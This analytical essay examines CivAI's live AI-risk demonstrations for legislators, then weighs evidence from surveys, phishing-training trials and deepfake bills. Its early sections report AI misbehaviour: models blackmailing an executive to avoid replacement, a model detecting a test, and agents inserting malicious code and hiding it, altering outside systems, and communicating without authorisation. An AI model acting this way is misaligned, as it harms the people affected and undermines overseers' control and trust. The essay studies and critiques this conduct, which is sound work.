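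"Willing" leaves out an important condition, which is that the researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives, for instance by telling the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. CivAI acknowledges on the demonstration's page that current models generally prefer an ethical solution when there is one and that these exact scenarios are unlikely in practice. The 96% figure therefore measures how often a model chose harm when the alternative was failure, and is very weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail its boss. An affair that comes to light seven minutes before a deletion is also a familiar sort of plot, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may simply have continued the story. If the email account were real, the executive would be harmed either way.

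Anthropic's later models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in the scenario, but Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described it as "specifically designed to see if I'll compromise my ethics". A model that behaves well because it has detected a test might behave differently elsewhere, which, as CivAI notes, makes good results hard to interpret.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists several incidents from 2026 that no researcher had scripted. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and, when discovered, tried to cover its tracks. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a testing company had misconfigured the set-up, and it altered another company's systems. In September Reuters reported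 that OpenAI agents had used at least ten more websites for unauthorised communication, several of which CivAI found. These incidents answer part of the complaint about contrived scenarios, because the agents did damage or broke rules without anyone setting up a situation to tempt them. They are weaker evidence for the fear in the blackmail story, because the UK institute described agents that followed instructions in unintended ways, and none of these accounts describes a model protecting itself from replacement.

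### Changed characters and the voice game

Another public demonstration shows visitors how, in CivAI's words, "a little extra training" on bad data can make a model malicious. This process, usually called fine-tuning, continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. The demonstration illustrates Hansen's comparison of AI to a dog whose behaviour after training nobody can be sure of. It is also relevant to misuse, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In a related demonstration, visitors compare how 20 leading models answer ethical, social and political questions. The news site The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, consistently chose Musk over Mahatma Gandhi.

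The most elaborate of these projects is a voice game, *We Need to Talk*, which CivAI (2025) launched on 21 August after six months of development. The player tries to change the minds of AI characters, who argue back, laugh, cry, whisper and yell. Some conversations are personal, such as one with a sick friend or an estranged father. In another storyline, *The Orion Project*, an invented company called BrainAI has built an AI smarter than humans, and the player has to persuade a researcher to tell his boss about its sudden improvement. Later the player talks to the company's chief executive, who could pause the work but does not want to upset his board, fall behind competitors or give up what he regards as humanity's greatest achievement. The physicist Max Tegmark showed the game at a Vatican meeting in September 2025.

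The story is about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In *We Need to Talk*, an article on why the nonprofit made the game, CivAI says it made the characters act as if they had goals. Players learn how convincingly current AI can plead and argue, which is useful to know after reading about chatbot psychosis. The game is not evidence that an AI would have goals without such instructions. The blackmail experiment, though artificial, is better evidence on that point because nobody asked the AI to blackmail anyone.

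Hansen came closest to giving a public view on such a future in his statement for the launch, which Speech Technology's *CivAI Launches AI Voice Game to Demonstrate the Future of AI* printed. He said that AI development will be safe only if many things go right and many people make the right decisions, and called this "a very fragile path". He added that companies were already facing hard choices about safety, and that anyone who assumes they will always choose correctly is putting "a lot of faith" in them. Hansen has said little else on record about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), human extinction or when either might come.

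He has been more specific about jobs. In December 2025 he told S&P Global's Scheid (2025) that AI could already do much of the work in many entry-level jobs, but the effects were only beginning because applying it still took specialised knowledge. He expected the first losses in jobs that need little background information, remote jobs, and jobs whose communication stays inside the company, where colleagues can catch the AI's mistakes. He thought AI might eventually affect workers at every level of experience and pay.

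Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, told Scheid that young workers were mainly suffering from a sluggish market and that AI's role could be overstated. Monthly hires in the US information sector had fallen by nearly 44% since January 2022, but that comparison starts ten months before ChatGPT came out, so the fall can't be attributed to AI alone. By May 2026, Hansen had somewhat more support. Loeb Center's *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect* (2026) reports a 13% drop in employment since 2022 among young workers in roles exposed to AI, mostly because employers did not create new posts. An ordinary slump that hit technology companies hardest could look much the same, so Zhao may still be partly right.

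### General rules and CivAI's turn towards advocacy

According to the Hermiston Herald, Hansen said during Krietzberg's session in February 2024 that it was "absolutely absurd" to expect policymakers to predict what AI laboratories will release and respond immediately. He wanted "higher-level, abstract restrictions" on how companies develop and release models. At the very least, he said, the rules should give companies a reason to think about what people will do with a model. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, whom Krietzberg also interviewed, proposed a legal duty of care for developers and compared releasing a powerful, uncontrollable open model to accidentally dumping a new chemical in Lake Erie.

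The liability proposal in Hansen's 2025 article is a rule of this general type. A court could ask whether a company took adequate precautions against its chatbot feeding people's delusions, even if no legislature had foreseen that problem. The drawback is that someone must still decide which precautions are adequate. If courts decide, they do so years later, after somebody has been hurt. The independent regulator that CivAI called for in October 2025 could decide sooner, but it would need staff who can keep up with the laboratories, which Hansen thinks legislators can't do.

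Rules that work after the fact are hard to apply to open-weight models, because a company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This was the subject of CivAI's second Wall Street Journal article, "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster", published on 11 August 2026. CivAI's press list credits the article only to the organisation, and nothing connects Hansen with it. Two days after it appeared, MacCarthy wrote that Andrew Yoon, CivAI's director of research, had asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards for help in starting a pandemic, and that the model answered. Yoon is therefore the most likely author, though MacCarthy does not mention the article.

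People who work on AI disagree about how to regulate open models. Lambert and Xu (2026) argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that openly shared technology is safe and secure and drives economic growth. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but wants open models to go through the same safety reviews as closed ones and would outlaw those that fail. CivAI's call for policies on open models is compatible with MacCarthy's position and does not imply a general ban.

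The founders' rule against pitching policies applies only to their briefings for lawmakers, and CivAI is now recruiting a policy analyst and a policy director. The director may work in Berkeley or Washington and will be CivAI's "point person for policy research and communication". On its recruitment page, CivAI says it wants a world that holds AI developers responsible for "externalities", the harm their products cause other people. In September 2026 a CivAI representative appeared on NBC's Meet the Press Now to discuss why regulation was urgent.

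Hansen's remarks to Krietzberg show that he was never neutral about whether to regulate AI. He made them when CivAI was still new and had a few demonstrations of fraud. CivAI can still decline to back a particular bill in front of legislators, but it can no longer fairly describe all its work as "foundational education".

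## Whether live demonstrations change what people understand

Hansen runs software in front of legislators instead of sending them a written briefing because, he told Krietzberg, policymakers had heard "a bajillion times" how AI helps fraudsters. "It hits qualitatively differently when you see it for yourself," he said, because the output is personal, interactive and immediate. The Hermiston Herald reported that he believed this moved AI crime in people's minds from "something that might be real to something that's definitely real right now". CivAI says on its website that it hopes people will deeply grasp what AI can do and make better decisions as a result.

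Researchers need to test separately whether a live demonstration impresses people, improves their understanding, and changes their decisions, because one effect could occur without the next.

### Who has already heard the warnings

Hansen was talking about fraud and deepfakes, and he was probably right that policymakers had already heard all about them. By May 2025, 25 states had passed laws on election deepfakes, according to Pluribus News.

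Larger risks were less familiar. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. He found it "humbling and startling" how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Researchers who briefed the British Parliament wrote in the Oxford Martin School's *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* that some visitors knew AI infrastructure in detail, while others were meeting many of the concepts for the first time.

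Hearing a warning for the first time may be enough to change what someone thinks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35, and the audience then asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after. They estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

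Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This evidence is limited because the attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers gave the talk. It still offers some support for Hansen's view, since the talk did little for people who had already heard a great deal about the subject, and he thinks a demonstration can reach them.

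Reading can also have an effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether human-sounding descriptions of AI change opinions, and found little sign that they do. But they also gave 97 of their 815 participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favorably. The evidence for this shift was very strong, with the data about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain some of the drop. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

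So an hour of words alone can change attitudes to AI, and Hansen's preference for demonstrations is justified only if they work better than that. Neither study included a demonstration. A fair test would randomly assign legislative staff to a demonstration or a written briefing with the same facts, then question both groups immediately and again some months later.

### Testimony

The direct evidence for the claim that a demonstration is hard to dismiss and makes a risk feel present is what participants have said. Krietzberg was shaken by a session in which he learned nothing new, Lowenthal called his a wake-up call, and Moore heard more people say they now really understood. All three already knew something about the subject, which makes their reactions more interesting than a novice's surprise would be. But none of them can say how he would have reacted to a good talk.

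Hansen described the experience as "not falsifiable", evidently meaning that nobody watching can suspect him of having prepared the result in advance. CivAI makes a similar claim when it calls its evidence "incontrovertible". Both descriptions are fair when applied to whether the software can produce a convincing email in 30 seconds, but they don't cover what a viewer then infers about crime or elections.

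Participants also tend to report an emotional reaction. Hansen said there is "almost always a pretty strong emotional impact", and CivAI describes its aim as "gut-level understanding". A gut feeling that AI fraud is real now is correct, but it could also leave someone badly wrong about how common the fraud is, and nobody can tell from such reactions whether it has.

Neither CivAI nor its funders appear to have published an evaluation of whether its demonstrations change what people understand. Such an evaluation need not be expensive. The Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *Demystifying AI Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a British programme of public events on AI where participants answered questions on postcards before and after. CivAI could similarly ask legislators what they think a voice clone costs, or what share of people click on a personalised phishing email, and compare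 their answers with the actual figures.

### Training people by fooling them

Employers have tried something similar on a far larger scale. In embedded training, a company sends its staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake. As in Hansen's demonstration, the lesson is personal and comes right after the deception.

The results are mostly disappointing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial that sent ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large Californian healthcare organisation. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other groups who clicked got either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them, as text to read or as questions and answers. Trained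 employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Tailoring the advice to the person's own mistake gave no consistent advantage, which counts against the idea that personalisation makes a lesson more memorable.

But most of these employees never absorbed the lesson, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Among people given the question-and-answer version, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing later. Completing the version that people only read brought no such benefit. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that people learn from the interaction itself. That fits Hansen's view, but answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

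Other trials suggest that reminding people about phishing helps more than teaching them about it. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training did not make the employees more resilient and may have made them more susceptible, but warnings attached to emails worked well. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. A notice that failing tests could have consequences protected people as well as the training material did. They concluded that people fall for phishing more because they aren't paying attention than because they lack knowledge.

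Being fooled harmlessly may even make people bolder. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees across 17 simulated phishing campaigns. After they adjusted for some people always clicking more than others, they found that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion, or showed people how to report a suspicious email, could largely remove the effect. This was not a randomised trial, so the result depends heavily on that adjustment.

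*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more encouraging figures, with the share of successful simulated attacks falling from 8.5% to an average of 4.2% over a year of repeated exercises. Such a fall can come from easier emails as well as better judgement, which is why Ho and colleagues insist on a control group. In their own trial, the share of recipients fooled ranged from 1–2% for some emails to more than 30% for others.

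CivAI's audiences sit through the whole session with someone there to explain it, so they are closer to the minority who finished the interactive training. The emotional impact that Hansen describes may also help, especially if the presenter gives people something definite to do, such as calling back on a known number. But these trials suggest that a single demonstration is unlikely to protect an election office. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gains in security knowledge had disappeared after one month, or after four to five months, so an official who was amazed by a demonstration may still click on a phishing link a few months later.

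### Two attempts to persuade legislators

Hansen's last claim, that understanding leads to better decisions, is the hardest to test. Two cases outside CivAI come reasonably close to testing it, because in both someone demonstrated AI to legislators to try to get a law passed.

The first took place in Georgia, where Brad Thomas, a Republican state representative, had written a bill to criminalize using deceptive deepfakes to influence an election. In March 2024 he played the state Senate's judiciary committee a recording in the voice of Colton Moore, a senator who opposed the bill and wasn't in the room. The committee could see on a screen that AI had made the voice, according to The Current's *Bill criminalizing AI use in deceptive election ads* (2024). The imitation Moore asked how using his voice to support a policy he rejected could be someone else's First Amendment right. Nover reported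 in *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia* that Thomas said he had used a version costing about $50, and that with a $1,000 one "your own mother wouldn't be able to tell the difference". The committee approved the bill 8–1.

The committee might well have approved the bill without the recording, since the Georgia House had already passed it 148–22 in February, as Capitol Beat's *Georgia House targets deepfakes in political ads* (2024) reported. About a week after the committee's vote, the full Senate tabled the bill, according to LegiScan's *GA HB986*, and it never became law.

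Thomas blamed the first bill's failure on a lack of awareness. The legislature "wasn't quite ready for AI yet", he said in WABE's *A proposed Georgia deepfake election interference law could return*, and he expected things to go better as his colleagues learned more. The House passed a successor 152–12 in March 2025, Capitol Beat (2025) reported, but the Senate rejected the House's version the following January, and Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists that bill as failed too. More than a dozen other states enacted election deepfake laws in 2024 alone, as far as anyone has reported without their legislators hearing a colleague's voice faked in committee.

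So ignorance was probably not the main obstacle. The American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia had objected that the original bill was vague and might criminalise protected speech, and it still opposed the criminal penalties after amendments. A person can be convinced that voice cloning is cheap and still share those objections. If the ACLU was right, a demonstration that got the bill passed would have made things worse.

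On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building, where congressional staffers tested tools that designed new viruses, faked audio and misrepresented drone deployments. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois toured the exhibits for half an hour. The center wrote in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) that it was "confident" the event would help motivate Congress to legislate.

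Within months the group had closed for lack of funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member wrote of the work's impact that "we don't really know". The staff member guesses that Foster left the exhibition "slightly more interested" and mentions that he has since attended other events on AI safety. The essay attributes the closure to hiring mistakes and funders' reluctance to pay for advocacy, so the closure is weak evidence about the exhibition.

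The group's clearest successes came from more ordinary work. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and in three cases an office accepted their edits to a draft bill, though none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe thought advocates would achieve little "if you can't tell Congress exactly what you'd like them to do", which directly challenges the founders' rule against pitching policies in CivAI's briefings. Hansen could reasonably answer that he is trying to improve decisions in general and has no bill to pass. But progress toward that aim is very hard to observe, since a legislator who votes differently after a briefing may not be voting better.

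### Objections and replies

A demonstration can show that something is possible without showing how often it happens. In Hansen's favour, many viewers are wrong about things a demonstration can correct, such as the time, money or skill a fake requires, and the presenter can simply state the frequency. After the phishing email, for instance, he could add a sentence saying that AI-personalised messages succeeded with 10% of recipients in the large university trial. Viewers would then have a fairly accurate picture of the risk as well as a frightening example.

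Vivid cases may also draw attention away from larger, less visible harms. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and a session on deepfakes could use all of it. Hansen partly addresses this by making the viewer the target, because a viewer who sees himself in an orange jumpsuit thinks about ordinary victims instead of Taylor Swift. This works for harms that happen to one person at one moment. A presenter who wants legislators to think about a gradual harm, such as a slow decline in entry-level hiring, will probably need a chart instead.

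Some evidence supports the worry about general distrust. The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) cites a study by Christian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who found that seeing a deepfake lowered people's trust in news even when it did not completely mislead them. CivAI also shows people deepfakes, but unlike a real attacker, it tells them what they are looking at, which may limit the damage. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes an experiment that put warnings about risks inside people's chatbot conversations. Participants became more doubtful about the correctness of particular answers, but their overall trust in chatbots showed no corresponding change. A good demonstration should have roughly this effect, though participants may have interpreted the trust question differently the second time, and the experiment concerned trust in chatbots rather than news.

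Another difficulty is that the presenter picks the scenario. The gap between 1–2% and 30% in the healthcare trial shows how much depends on that choice. Someone could have made employees look either hopeless or perfectly safe by selecting the right email. Hansen's emphasis on interaction is the best reply. When viewers supply their own photograph, home town or prompt, they can see that the result doesn't depend on one rehearsed example, and CivAI's public tools let them try it without a presenter. But CivAI still decides which tools to build, so a sceptical legislator could usefully ask to see an attempt that fails.

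Future risks are the hardest for Hansen to demonstrate, because nobody can show that something is "definitely real right now" when it hasn't happened yet. CivAI's blackmail demonstration shows a possible early sign of loss of control, in a situation that researchers built to produce it. A viewer who takes it as a preview has accepted an argument about how such behaviour will develop in more capable systems, and that argument needs examining. Kestin and Soares' audience at least heard counterarguments for half an hour. A demonstration may be a good way to start a conversation about future risks, but most of the persuading and checking still has to be done in words.
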